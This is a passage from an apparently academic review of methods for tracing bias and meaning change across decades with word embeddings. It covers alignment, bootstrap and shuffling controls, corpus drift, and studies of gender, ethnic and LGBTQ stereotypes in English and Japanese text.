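| Google Books, English, all genres | 850 billion | 1800–1999 |
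| Google Books, English fiction | 75 billion | 1800–1999 |
| COHA | 410 million | 1810–2009 |
| Google Books, French | 190 billion | 1800–1999 |
| Google Books, German | 43 billion | 1800–1999 |
| Google Books, Chinese | 60 billion | 1950–1999 |

COHA, the Corpus of Historical American English, averages about 20 million words a decade. It is about 2,000 times smaller than the largest Google corpus, but its compilers balanced the genres. Hamilton and colleagues left out Google's books from the 2000s because Google had changed how it sampled them.

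They built the embeddings with three algorithms, which all learn from the four words on either side of a word. The two that did best were word2vec, which learns by predicting nearby words, and SVD, which compresses a large table of word-pair counts into 300 numbers per word. To detect a trend between two words, such as *gay* and *happy*, they computed the cosine between the words' embeddings in each decade, then Spearman's correlation between the cosines and the dates. The same test can be run on a bias score instead of the cosine.

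That correlation shows whether a series rose or fell consistently, but not by how much. A score that creeps up by 0.001 every decade has a correlation of 1, exactly like a score that climbs by 0.1. To get the size of the change, a researcher can fit a line,

$$s_t=a+bt+e_t$$

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the score in decade *t*, *b* is the change per decade, and *e<sub>t</sub>* is whatever the line misses.

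Hamilton and colleagues tested their method on 28 changes in meaning that earlier scholars had documented. With word2vec and the full English corpus, every trend had the right direction and 89% were statistically significant. With word2vec and COHA, 88% had the right direction but only 50% were significant, compared with 63% for SVD. A study that finds no significant trend in a corpus of COHA's size is therefore weak evidence that a bias was stable, because both methods missed more than a third of the known changes there.

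### When decades need aligning

Two embeddings can contain the same associations and still have different numbers, because nothing fixes the direction of the axes. In an invented example with two numbers per word, *she* is (1, 0) and *nurse* is (0.8, 0.6) in the 1900s. In the 1910s, the whole space is rotated by a quarter of a circle, so *she* is (0, 1) and *nurse* is (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine between *she* and *nurse* is 0.8 in both decades, but the cosine between *nurse* in the 1900s and *nurse* in the 1910s is 0, as if the word had changed completely.

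Anyone who wants to follow one word's vector across decades has to undo such turns first. Hamilton and colleagues use a method called orthogonal Procrustes, which looks for the rotation that brings one decade's vectors as close as possible to the next decade's:

$$R^{(t)}=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert QW^{(t)}-W^{(t+1)}\rVert_F$$

*W*<sup>(*t*)</sup> is a table with one column of numbers for each word in decade *t*. The condition *Q*<sup>⊤</sup>*Q* = *I* lets *Q* rotate or flip the space but not stretch it. The double bars with the subscript *F* mean the square root of the sum of all the squared differences. The exact solution is *Q* = *UV*<sup>⊤</sup>, where *U*Σ*V*<sup>⊤</sup> is the singular value decomposition of *W*<sup>(*t*+1)</sup>*W*<sup>(*t*)⊤</sup>. In the example, this *Q* turns the older vector for *nurse* into (−0.6, 0.8), and the cosine between the two versions of the word becomes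 1.

Bias scores such as the WEAT don't need this step, because they use only cosines between words in the same decade. Turning both words by the same rotation leaves their product unchanged:

$$(Qu)\cdot(Qv)=u^\top Q^\top Qv=u\cdot v$$

Rotating one decade's word vectors to align them with another's doesn't change their lengths or the angles between them, so the cosine similarity between two words from the same decade stays the same. Alignment therefore can't create or remove a trend in a bias score computed from these similarities. It is still useful for checking whether a word kept its meaning.

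### Random variation

The surviving text from a decade is only a sample of what people wrote, and training adds some randomness of its own. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, measured both effects in small corpora, with four algorithms. First they trained 50 embeddings on identical text. Then they changed the order of the documents. Finally they used the bootstrap, which means drawing documents at random, and putting each one back after drawing it, until the new corpus has as many as the old one. Some documents then appear several times. Others don't appear at all, and with *N* documents the chance of that is

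$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^N\approx\frac{1}{e}\approx 0.37$$

One of their corpora held about 20 million words of opinions from a US appeals court, roughly as much as an average decade of COHA. In one bootstrap run, the nearest words to *pregnancy* were *viability*, *pregnancies* and *abortion*. In another, they were *trimester*, *surgery* and *incarceration*. A researcher who had only one of these embeddings might write about abortion law or about prisons, depending on which one it was. In some cases, the lists of the ten nearest words from two runs had no words in common.

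Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over many bootstrap samples. To measure a trend this way, a researcher would compute the bias score in each sample of each decade and report both the average and the spread. A bias score should vary less than a list of neighbours, since it averages many cosines. Lists of neighbours are also an unreliable measure of stability, because the results depend on how many neighbours the researcher counts (*Word Embeddings*, 2020). The risk of a false trend is greatest in early decades with little text. *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures* (2022) cites evidence that embeddings become more stable as the corpus grows. As with repeated tests of people, noise largely cancels out in an average over many groups but makes the groups' ranking look less stable than it was.

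### Word frequency and shuffled text

Hamilton and colleagues proposed a "law of conformity", which holds that common words change meaning more slowly than rare ones. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested it by shuffling five-word strings from twentieth-century fiction in Google Books between decades, so that each "decade" held an even mix of the whole century and no real change was possible. Words still seemed to change, and the correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.747, almost the same as the −0.748 found with the real dates. The program has few examples of a rare word to learn from, so the word's vector moves more from one sample to the next, even if its meaning stays the same.

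The average change was larger with the real dates than with the shuffled ones, so some of it was genuine. But the size of a change is hard to interpret until the researcher knows how much change the same method finds in shuffled text. *Time-Out* (2019) uses this control to compare the noise levels of different methods. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey of the field, treats the existence of such laws as an open question.

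A word's frequency can also skew its bias score. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings on the English Wikipedia and scored each word by how much closer it was to female words than to male ones. Common words tended to score as male. They still did after the researchers shuffled all 1.7 billion words in the text, which removes every real association but leaves each word's frequency unchanged. Their explanation is that embeddings encode frequency as well as meaning, and male words are more frequent than female ones. Wikipedia contains *he* 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times.

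This could produce a false trend in two ways. A job title that becomes more common could drift towards male words even if writers use it exactly as before. And if *she* becomes nearly as common as *he*, the distortion should weaken, making common words appear to lean less male. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) found in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* that *she* became more common in English books through the 1990s. Part of any measured decline in gender bias over that period could therefore come from the metric, but we would need to test for it to know how much.

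To check whether changes in word frequency produce a false trend, a researcher has to shuffle the words within each decade, the way Valentini and colleagues shuffled Wikipedia. Each decade then keeps its own word frequencies, and any trend left in the scores comes from those frequencies alone. Shuffling text between decades won't reveal the problem, because it gives each word the same frequency in every decade.

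Another remedy is to skip embeddings and count. Valentini and colleagues recommend a score based on how often a word appears near female words (*A*) and near male words (*B*):

$$\text{Bias}_{\text{PMI}}(w)=\log\frac{P(w\mid A)}{P(w\mid B)}$$

Suppose that *accountant* makes up 30 of every million words near female words and 40 of every million near male words. The score is log(30/40), or −0.29, a male lean. Each probability is a share of the words near one gender's words, so the larger total number of male words doesn't affect the score. In the tests, the score leaned slightly male at every word frequency, with no clear trend as frequency changed. However, it is noisy for rare words and misses indirect links, such as those between synonyms that never appear together.

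### The changing contents of Google Books

Google Books is like a library with one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a book that hardly anyone read. Most of the books came from university libraries, and Pechenick and colleagues found that scientific writing made up a growing share of them during the twentieth century. Capitalized *Figure*, as in a chart caption, became more common than *figure* in the 1960s. When the researchers ranked words and symbols by how much each contributed to the difference between the 1950s and the 1980s, the two parentheses came first.

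If a corpus contains more scientific papers in later decades, the associations of words such as *women* and *elderly* could change even if novelists and journalists wrote about these groups exactly as before. Attitudes could falsely appear to improve if the papers describe a group more neutrally than other texts do, or to worsen if the papers mention it mainly in connection with disease.

Pechenick and colleagues recommend using only the second version of Google's English fiction corpus, from 2012. The first version was also meant to be fiction, but words like *patients* and *therapy* rose so sharply in it that it must have included medical journals. HistWords uses the 2012 data. Even so, when Hamilton and colleagues looked for the fiction words that had changed most since the 1900s, some algorithms picked out *special*, *cover* and *romance*, whose apparent change came from advertisements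 on book covers.

A single prolific author can also have a large effect on a fiction corpus. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and *Lanny* appears more often than *Hitler* in the fiction corpus during most of the Second World War. Scanning errors are another problem. In books from around 1800, the software confused the old long *s* with *f*, reading *same* as *fame*. The same error can turn *wise* into *wife*, which would affect counts of female words.

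A researcher can't bootstrap the books in Google's public data because Google, for copyright reasons, released only short strings of words, without information about the books they came from. COHA avoids most of the genre problem, but its trends are noisier because it is small. Since the two corpora have different weaknesses, a trend that appears in both is more believable than one that appears in only one of them.

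### Words that change meaning

In 1900, *gay* usually meant cheerful or showy. Around 1950, its meaning began to shift towards that of *homosexual* and *lesbian*. A researcher who used it as a label for gay people would find very positive associations in the early decades and much less positive ones later. They might report that attitudes had worsened, even though the early scores have nothing to do with gay people.

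To check whether a word has changed meaning, a researcher can align the decades and measure how similar the word is to its earlier self. *The Macroscope* (Li, Engelthaler and colleagues, 2019) presents a website that does this. Between 1850 and 2000, the similarity is 0.74 for *happy*, 0.47 for *car* and 0.08 for *broadcast*, which once meant scattering seed. There is no agreed cut-off, so the researcher should also read the nearest words in each decade. It also helps to use several labels for each group and to start the series only when a label has its present meaning, though the later start makes the series much shorter for some groups.

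The association between two words can also stay strong, or become strong again, while its meaning changes. Durrheim and colleagues describe Rodman's study of *New York Times* articles about equality. The words *social* and *equality* became less closely associated between 1855 and 1955, as writers stopped using *social equality* as a euphemism in connection with racial segregation. The association was stronger again by 2016, but in articles about economic relationships and social justice. Someone looking only at the cosine similarities might conclude that the old association had returned.

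The words that measure valence raise a similar problem. To estimate how positive a word's surroundings were in a given year, Li and colleagues average the ratings of the words that appeared near it:

$$V_t(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{c\in C_t(w)}\,r(c)$$

*C<sub>t</sub>*(*w*) is the set of words found near *w* in year *t*, and *r*(*c*) is the rating of each word *c* in that set. The set changes every year, but the ratings don't, because they all come from people alive today. *Awful* once meant awe-inspiring, so if an old book calls a preacher awful as a compliment, the method counts it as an insult. Ratings from 1850 don't exist, so no remedy is perfect. The researcher can drop every rated word whose meaning shifted and check whether the trend remains. The researcher can also ignore the ratings and measure, within each decade's own embedding, how close the group's name is to a few words that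 kept their meaning, such as *happy*.

### Dynamic embeddings and embedding regression

Training word vectors separately for each decade works badly when a decade has little text. Dynamic embeddings let the decades share information. In the simplest version, called chronological training, each decade's training starts from the previous decade's vectors instead of from random numbers. Other versions train all the decades together and penalise large changes in a word's vector from one decade to the next.

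This sharing means that dynamic embeddings can hide changes in bias, whereas separate embeddings tend to exaggerate them. If a word hardly appears in a decade, its vector stays near its starting point, and its old bias carries over whether or not writers still held it. Hamilton and colleagues, who started their word2vec embeddings this way, warn that common words may seem to change more because the program updates them more often.

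Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart (2023), in *Embedding Regression*, offer a method that doesn't train a new embedding for each decade at all. It has four steps:

1. Start with a large existing embedding, for example one trained on Wikipedia.
2. Find each use of the target word in the historical text, and average the vectors of the words around it.
3. Multiply that average by a fixed table of numbers that plays down very common words, such as *the*. This gives one vector for each use.
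4. Run a regression that predicts these vectors from the date, the author's party or anything else known about the text.

The regression is

$$Y=X\beta+E$$

Each row of *Y* is the vector for one use of the word, *X* records facts about that use, and *E* is the error. If *X* records only whether a use comes from the 1950s or the 1990s, the first row of *β* is the word's average vector in the 1950s and the second is the change in that average from the 1950s to the 1990s.

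Because the method treats each use as an observation, it allows ordinary statistical tests. Resampling the uses many times and recomputing *β* each time shows how much the estimate varies, which gives a standard error. Randomly reassigning the decades among the uses shows how large a change could arise by chance. If many uses come from the same book, it is safer to resample whole books, because otherwise one author's habits would be counted as independent evidence.

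Rodriguez and colleagues tried their method on Rodman's newspaper data, in which the first 25-year period contains only 71 documents. Their method followed trends in a hand-coded standard about as well as chronological training did, and it ran in a few milliseconds instead of about five hours.

Its weakness is that the surrounding words keep their vectors from the existing embedding. If that embedding comes from modern text, *awful* is treated as meaning "terrible" even in 1855, which is the same problem as with modern raters. Training the embedding on text from the whole period would reduce the problem, but each word would still have only one meaning for all decades.

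Recent work corrects a further error, which can make two groups seem to converge. Suppose a researcher computes the average vector for each group's name in every decade and measures the distance between the two. The expected squared distance is

$$E\lVert\hat u-\hat v\rVert^2=\lVert u-v\rVert^2+\frac{\tau_u}{n_u}+\frac{\tau_v}{n_v}$$

where *u* and *v* are the true averages, *n* is the number of uses, and *τ* is how much single uses vary. The last two terms are pure noise, but they are always positive. If *τ* is 60 for both groups and each name occurs 20 times in the 1850s, they add 3 + 3 = 6. If each name occurs 2,000 times in the 1990s, they add only 0.06. Writers could have treated the two groups identically all along, and the groups would still seem to grow much more alike. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, examine this bias and propose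 a correction for the squared distance. The free software for embedding regression now applies it, according to the manual, *Package ‘conText’* (2026).

### One trend put through every check

Suppose a researcher measures bias against an immigrant group in American books and newspapers. The bias score is how much closer the group's names are to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones, minus the same figure for the majority's names. It falls from 0.30 in the 1900s to 0.12 in the 1990s, a drop of 0.18. All the numbers here are invented. The table shows the effect of applying one correction after another.

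| Correction | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.18 |
| Give each genre the same share of the text in every decade | 0.14 |
| Remove a name for the group that changed meaning | 0.12 |
| Remove pleasant and unpleasant words that changed meaning | 0.11 |
| Subtract the drop that remains after shuffling the words within each decade (0.04) | 0.07 |

The last step is approximate because the distortion from frequency may not simply add to the real association. As a check, the researcher also computes the score from counts, and it falls too.

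The researcher tests for chance last, because the tests have to use the corrected score. In 200 bootstrap samples of the books and newspaper issues, 95% of the drops lie between 0.02 and 0.12. When the researcher shuffles whole documents between decades 200 times, 95% of the results lie between a rise of 0.04 and a drop of 0.04. The actual drop of 0.07 is outside that range. This would count as a real change in how the texts describe the group, though it is less than half the raw trend. It could still reflect new topics or changed facts, such as fewer reports of crime in immigrant neighbourhoods, so the researcher would have to read some of the passages before calling it a change in attitude.

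If the drop had vanished with each genre's share held constant, it would have come from a change in the collection's mix of genres rather than in how people wrote within each genre. If shuffling the words within each decade had produced a drop of 0.11, word frequency alone could have explained all of the drop that remained after the genre adjustment.

If the bootstrap range ran from a rise of 0.05 to a drop of 0.15, the researcher couldn't tell whether the bias was stable or fell by half. To conclude that it was stable, the researcher would need a narrow range around zero, such as a rise or drop of at most 0.02, and evidence that the same method can detect a change large enough to matter.

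## Stereotypes of women and minorities in twentieth-century text

*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) measured how American text linked women, Asian Americans and Hispanic Americans with particular jobs and traits between the 1910s and the 1990s. Several later studies build on its design. The 2018 results suggest that, on average, jobs became less strongly associated with men after the 1950s, while their order from most male to most female changed much less. The evidence on personality traits is weaker because the trait scores match people's ratings only loosely.

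### The word lists and the score

The historical analysis uses the HistWords embeddings for nine decades, and the present-day tests use an embedding trained on about 100 billion words of Google News. Twenty words such as *he*, *son* and *uncle* stand for men, and twenty such as *she*, *daughter* and *aunt* stand for women. Ethnic groups are harder to name in a single word, so surnames stand for them, such as *Wong*, *Chen* and *Singh* for Asian Americans and *Ruiz* and *Gomez* for Hispanic Americans. The method can't cover Black Americans, because the procedure for choosing surnames gave almost identical lists for Black and white Americans.

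The words to be scored are occupations and adjectives. Garg and colleagues left out job titles that already name a gender, such as *fireman*. They averaged the vectors of each group's words into one group vector and then computed what they call the relative norm distance:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_{m\in M}\left(\lVert v_m-v_1\rVert-\lVert v_m-v_2\rVert\right)$$

*M* is the list of occupations or adjectives, *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the two group vectors, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. If group 1 is men and group 2 is women, a positive score means that the words are closer to the vector for women. One sentence in the article reverses the subtraction, but the charts follow the formula. The charts show the average per word instead of the sum.

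Suppose the vector for men is (0.8, 0.6), the vector for women is (0.6, 0.8), and the vector for *engineer* is (1, 0). The distance from *engineer* to men is √(0.2² + 0.6²) = 0.63, and the distance to women is √(0.4² + 0.8²) = 0.89. The score is the first distance minus the second, 0.63 − 0.89 = −0.26, which means *engineer* leans male. If *nurse* is (0, 1), its score is +0.26, and the average for the two jobs is zero even though each leans strongly toward one gender.

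Using distances instead of cosines makes little difference. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so a higher cosine always means a shorter distance. Garg and colleagues report that scores from the two versions correlated above 0.97 in their tests.

### Checks against the census and people's ratings

Readers from 1920 can't be surveyed now about their views of nurses, so Garg and colleagues compared their scores with the available outside data. The last column of the table gives *r*², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains.

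| What they compared with the scores | Number of items | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of each job in 2015, Google News embedding | 66 jobs | 50% |
| Women's share of each job, separately for each decade | about 70 jobs | 12% to 29% |
| Online workers' ratings of how male or female a job seems | 44 jobs | 66% |
| Ratings of adjectives as male or female, 1977 and 1990 | 230 adjectives | 6% to 13% |
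| Hispanic share of each job in 2010 | 64 jobs | 28% |
| Asian share of each job in 2010 | 64 jobs | 7% |
| Princeton students' choices of traits for Chinese people | 35 scores | 15% |
| Change in those choices between the first and third surveys | 12 adjectives | 47% |

#### Job shares

The Google News result depends on the embedding. When Garg and colleagues repeated the test, women's share of a job explained only 15% of the variation with embeddings from general web text and 10% with embeddings from Wikipedia. Caliskan and colleagues also used web text, but their correlation of 0.90 means that women's share explained 81% of the variation, so the choice of jobs and formula probably matters a great deal.

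Some surnames are also ordinary words, which can distort the ethnic scores. For example, the job most closely associated with white surnames was *smith*, and the researchers had to drop it from the regressions.

For the historical decades, they fitted a line for each embedding, with the score on one side and the percentage of women minus the percentage of men on the other:

$$\text{score}=a+b\,(p_{\text{women}}-p_{\text{men}})$$

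Here *a* is the expected score for a job with equal numbers of men and women. Garg and colleagues argue that the lines are similar enough for a given score to indicate about the same share of women in any decade. Their estimates only partly support this. The value of *a* was −0.049 in the 1950s and −0.028 in the 1990s, so for a job that was evenly mixed in both decades, the expected lean toward men shrank by about 40%. A score of −0.03 corresponds to 88% women on the 1950s line and 45% on the 1990s line.

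This shift suggests that text became less male-leaning about jobs even after allowing for women's entry into them. But *a* had fallen from −0.031 in the 1930s to a low point in the 1950s, so most of the later improvement only reversed that fall. Part of the improvement may also be an artifact of *she* becoming more frequent relative to *he*.

#### Stereotypes or job shares?

A score that merely followed job shares would tell us about the labour market and little about stereotypes. Garg and colleagues therefore brought in ratings from American online workers, who had judged whether each job was stereotypically male or female. For the 44 jobs with both kinds of data, they ran one regression on the two together:

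$$\text{score}_i=a+b\,\text{share}_i+c\,\text{rating}_i+e_i$$

The share of women in a job explains 45% of the variation in these scores on its own, people's ratings of how feminine the job is explain 66%, and the two together explain 67%. Job shares therefore add only about one percentage point to what the ratings explain. In the joint regression, the ratings still had a clear effect (*p* < 0.00001), but job shares did not (*p* = 0.203). Among jobs with the same share of women, the embedding tends to place those that people see as more feminine closer to women.

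This is good evidence that the news embedding follows stereotypes more closely than it follows job shares. Job shares may still influence it, since people learn what a typical nurse looks like partly from meeting nurses. The shares and the ratings correlate at about 0.73, which makes their effects hard to separate with only 44 jobs. Garg and colleagues also had to match job titles to census categories by hand, which adds errors to the shares but not to the ratings. The ratings and the news articles are both recent, so the result may not hold for the 1920s.

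Some mismatches have nothing to do with stereotypes. *Secretary* scored as more male relative to its actual workforce than any other job, perhaps because so many newspaper articles are about cabinet secretaries.

#### Adjectives

The psychologists Williams and Best published ratings of how strongly people associated 300 adjectives, such as *headstrong*, *fickle* and *talkative*, with men or women. Garg and colleagues dropped 70 adjectives that were too rare, then compared the 1977 ratings with the 1970s embedding and the 1990 ratings with the 1990s one. The match was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was weak, and the ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the embeddings' adjective scores. This weakness matters because most of the paper's conclusions about changing stereotypes, as opposed to changing jobs, come from adjectives.

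The Princeton surveys were also used to check whether the scores track changes in stereotypes over time. When students picked a trait for Chinese people more often in the third survey than in the first, its score tended to shift toward Chinese surnames. This is the paper's most relevant test for studying trends, and the result is encouraging, but the fit has only 12 points, so one or two unusual words can change it a lot.

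### What changed for women

The average score across all occupations leaned towards men in every decade. It moved steadily towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s, while women's average share of the same occupations rose. This match is weak evidence that one follows the other, since any two series that rose after the 1950s would match about as well.

The order of the jobs changed much less than the average did. *Nurse* was the most female job in all nine decades. With the word2vec embeddings, the job scores of the 1910s and the 1990s had a correlation of 0.72. The correlations between neighbouring decades were only a little higher, at 0.75 to 0.86, and much of their shortfall from 1 must be noise. If all of it were noise, the true correlation between the 1910s and the 1990s would be about 0.9. Word2vec carries vectors over from one decade to the next, which exaggerates continuity somewhat,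 but the SVD embeddings, which have no such link, gave a correlation of 0.81 between the same two decades.

#### A break in the 1960s and 1970s

Garg and colleagues then examined when the adjective associations changed. They scored several hundred adjectives in each decade and correlated the scores between every pair of decades. The decades formed two groups, one up to the 1960s and one from the 1970s on, with higher correlations within each group than between them. To test this break, they measured how much the correlations changed from each decade to the next and compared each change with all the others. The change from the 1960s to the 1970s stood out most (*p* < 0.0001). They link it to the women's movement, which was at its height in those years.

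The date of the shift is less certain than it looks in the chart. With SVD, the largest step came between the 1970s and the 1980s for both adjectives and occupations, but with word2vec, the largest step for occupations came between the 1980s and the 1990s. A shift some time after 1960 is likely, but the embeddings are not enough to link it to a particular movement, and the contents of libraries changed over the same years. The shift was also partial, since the SVD adjective scores of the 1910s and the 1990s still had a correlation of 0.76.

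#### Competence and appearance

Two shorter word lists show which traits' gender associations changed. The first has 28 words for competence, such as *logical*, *clever* and *wise*. These words were more closely associated with men in the 1960s, but the association moved towards women by 0.005 per decade until the 1990s (*p* = 0.004). At that rate, the difference would have disappeared a little after 2020.

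The second list has 25 words for physical appearance, such as *gorgeous*, *plump* and *ugly*, and its trend was not significant (*p* = 0.27). The estimated trend was about 0.002 per decade towards women, with a margin of error that includes the 0.005 found for competence. The data therefore don't show that the association of women with looks was stable, although readers often interpret them that way. They do rule out a large move of appearance words away from women. *Attractive* was among the ten adjectives most associated with women in the 1920s and again in every decade from the 1960s to the 1990s.

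The lists of top adjectives make the change in tone easier to see, though Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into single words.

| Decade | Five most female adjectives |
|---|---|
| 1910s | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet |
| 1950s | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid |
| 1990s | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring |

An adjective is close to female words if it appears in similar contexts, even when it doesn't describe women. *Hysterical* was among the five adjectives closest to female words in the 1920s but outside the top hundred by the 1990s, while *emotional* moved closer. *Masculine* ranked third in the 1980s, probably because writers used it when discussing gender, not to describe women as manly.

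### Asian Americans and other groups

In the 1910s, the adjectives most strongly associated with Asian surnames, relative to white surnames, included *barbaric*, *monstrous*, *hateful* and *cruel*. By the 1990s they included *inhibited*, *passive*, *complacent* and *sensitive*. Garg and colleagues read the later list as a newer stereotype that replaced the older one. Words for outsiders, such as *bizarre* and *devious*, became less associated with Asian surnames through most of the century, except around the Second World War.

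The adjective scores for Asian surnames changed most sharply between the 1950s and 1960s (*p* = 0.011) and between the 1970s and 1980s (*p* < 0.001). The researchers link the first break to the 1965 law that opened the country to more Asian immigrants, and the second to continued immigration and a growing second generation. They describe the change for Hispanic surnames, their comparison group, as steady. But the same test also shows a break for that group between the 1920s and 1930s (*p* = 0.002), which is more significant than the first Asian break, and they give no historical reason for it. Because the test finds a break in the comparison group too, it is a weak basis for explaining any particular break.

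Given the Princeton check, the decline in hostile words is probably partly real. But immigration also made Asian surnames more common in American text, and embeddings tend to place rare names closer to unpleasant words. Garg and colleagues showed that the vectors within each group of names were about equally spread out in every decade, so the reliability of the group averages didn't change much. That doesn't rule out an effect of name frequency. Shuffling the words within each decade would test for it.

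They also trained embeddings on *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005 and compared words for Islam with words for Christianity. The words for Islam were closer to terrorism-related words throughout, and moved closer still after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001. The change in the news is enough to explain this shift, so the shift is hard to use as evidence about attitudes.

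### Later studies of gender

Jones, Amin and colleagues (2019), in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, measured how strongly English-language books linked men or women with career, family, science and the arts. Stereotypical associations generally weakened, but at the end of the twentieth century books still linked career and science more with men, and family and the arts more with women.

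The male lean of careers is the link between men and careers minus the link between women and careers, so it can shrink because the first weakens or because the second grows. Jones and colleagues found that it shrank because the second grew. The link between men and family also grew, while the links between men and careers and between women and family stayed about the same. The researchers compare women's stronger link to careers and largely unchanged link to family with the "second shift", the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's name for the housework that employed women do after their paid work.

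In *Changes in Gender Stereotypes Over Time*, Bhatia and Bhatia used lists of traits from psychologists' standard questionnaires, which makes their results easier to compare with surveys. They found that gender bias weakened over the twentieth century, mainly for stereotypically feminine traits rather than masculine ones, and mainly for personality traits rather than physical ones. The result for physical traits is consistent with Garg's appearance words, which showed no clear trend.

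It is unclear from surveys which gender stereotypes should have changed in text. Bhatia and Bhatia cite an analysis of US opinion polls of 30,000 adults from 1946 to 2018, which found that people came to see women as more communal (warm and caring) and more competent, but no more assertive. If the public increasingly saw women as communal, the weaker feminine bias in text is surprising. Writers may have begun to describe men with feminine traits more often, which would shrink the difference between men and women without weakening the link between women and those traits. Bhatia and Bhatia also cite a comparison of surveys from 1983 and 2014 that found gender stereotypes largely unchanged.

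Song lyrics show a similar pattern to books. Boghrati and Berger (2022), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Consumer Culture*, analysed a quarter of a million songs from 50 years and found that lyrics were less likely to associate women than men with desirable traits such as competence, a gap that narrowed but did not close. Because the songs are a separate body of text, this is a better test of Garg's competence result than another study of the same books. Jones and colleagues used HistWords, as Garg did, so their agreement with Garg is partly a result of using the same data.

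#### Japan before and after 1945

Almost all of this work is about English. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, trained a separate embedding on Japanese books and magazines for each year of the twentieth century. They scored 85 words for home, 551 for work and 35 for politics by how much closer each was to female words than to male ones. Japan is a good case because the law changed abruptly. Under the American-led occupation after the Second World War, women gained the vote, and a new constitution and labour law promised them equal treatment.

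To see whether the trends changed at the end of the war, the researchers fitted an interrupted time series:

$$S_t=\alpha_0+\beta_0t+\alpha_1D_t+\beta_1D_tt+e_t$$

*S<sub>t</sub>* is the score in year *t*, and *D<sub>t</sub>* is 0 before 1945 and 1 afterwards. *β*<sub>0</sub> is the prewar slope, and *β*<sub>1</sub> is the change in slope. The table shows the total movement in each period, which is the slope multiplied by the number of years. A positive number means a move towards women.

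| Words for | 1900–1944 | 1946–1998 | Did the slope change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | −0.004 | +0.003 | Not significantly (*p* = 0.09) |
| Work | −0.007 | +0.008 | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| Politics | −0.012 | +0.012 | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |

Work and politics became less associated with women before the war and more associated with them afterwards, by almost the same amount. Leaving aside any jump around 1945, a comparison of only 1900 and 1998 would have shown hardly any change in either. Both were still more associated with men at the end. Home was the most strongly associated with women of the three throughout, and neither of its slopes differed significantly from zero. The evidence that it stayed flat is not very strong, though, because when Sakai and colleagues started the postwar period a year later, in 1947, the change in slope became significant, towards a stronger association between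 women and home.

The timing fits the reforms, but Sakai and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of new laws from the effects of women's entry into jobs or wider cultural change. The prewar decline may have more to do with what Japan published. Militarist and nationalist writing expanded in the 1930s, and the share of male authors reached an estimated 92% in 1944. The results for the last decades are less certain because the collection contains only works whose copyright has expired and so shrinks sharply from about 1970.

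They checked their scores against census data on women's share of 18 occupations, including lawyer and geisha. Across all occupations and years the correlation was 0.36, so women's share of an occupation explained about 13% of the variation in its score. A pooled correlation like this can come mostly from lasting differences between occupations. Correlations within single occupations would show whether a score changes as the workforce changes, but these were based on at most nine census years, and none was significant.

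#### Where the studies agree

| Study | What weakened | What stayed or showed no clear trend |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Male lean of jobs and of competence words | Appearance words |
| Jones and colleagues | Male lean of career and science, female lean of family and arts | Links between men and careers and between women and family |
| Bhatia and Bhatia | Bias in feminine and personality traits | Bias in masculine and physical traits |
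| Boghrati and Berger | Men's advantage in competence words in songs | Part of the same advantage |
| Sakai and colleagues | Male lean of work and politics after 1945 | Female lean of home |

The studies agree most about public life. Women became more closely associated with paid work in American and other English-language books and in Japan, and with competence in both books and songs. The association between women and home or family hardly weakened in either language, and there is little sign that their association with physical appearance weakened. The studies disagree about masculine traits. Bhatia and Bhatia found that the gender associations of these traits were relatively unchanged, but those of Garg's competence words, many of which people think of as masculine, did change. The two studies used different word lists, and the gender association of *intelligent* may have changed differently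 from that of *aggressive*.

Averages over many words also hide reversals for individual words. Sakai and colleagues describe work by Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans in which *engineer* became less associated with men and *nurse* less associated with women over the century, but *journalist* shifted from a male association to a female one after the early 1950s.

### "Gay" and "homosexual" in the *New York Times*

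All these studies assume that the words for a group keep their role while attitudes change. In *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) found a case where two words for the same people led to opposite conclusions. They studied *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2015, including nearly 94,000 paragraphs that mention LGBTQ people.

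Dehumanization means perceiving or treating people as less than human. The researchers chose four signs of it that they could measure in text:

- **Negative evaluation:** the average valence of the words in a paragraph, the valence of the 500 words closest to the group's name in an embedding, and whether the verbs around the name imply that the writer approves.
- **Denial of agency:** whether people in the group are the subjects of active verbs such as *search* or passive ones such as *wait*, and how powerful the words closest to the group's name are.
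- **Moral disgust:** how close the name is to words such as *disgust* and *sin*.
- **Vermin:** how close the name is to words such as *rats* and *cockroaches*.

They excluded the group's own names from the valence scores because raters had given *gay* 0.39 and *homosexual* 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for *heterosexual*. Including those names would have lowered the group's score each time one appeared.

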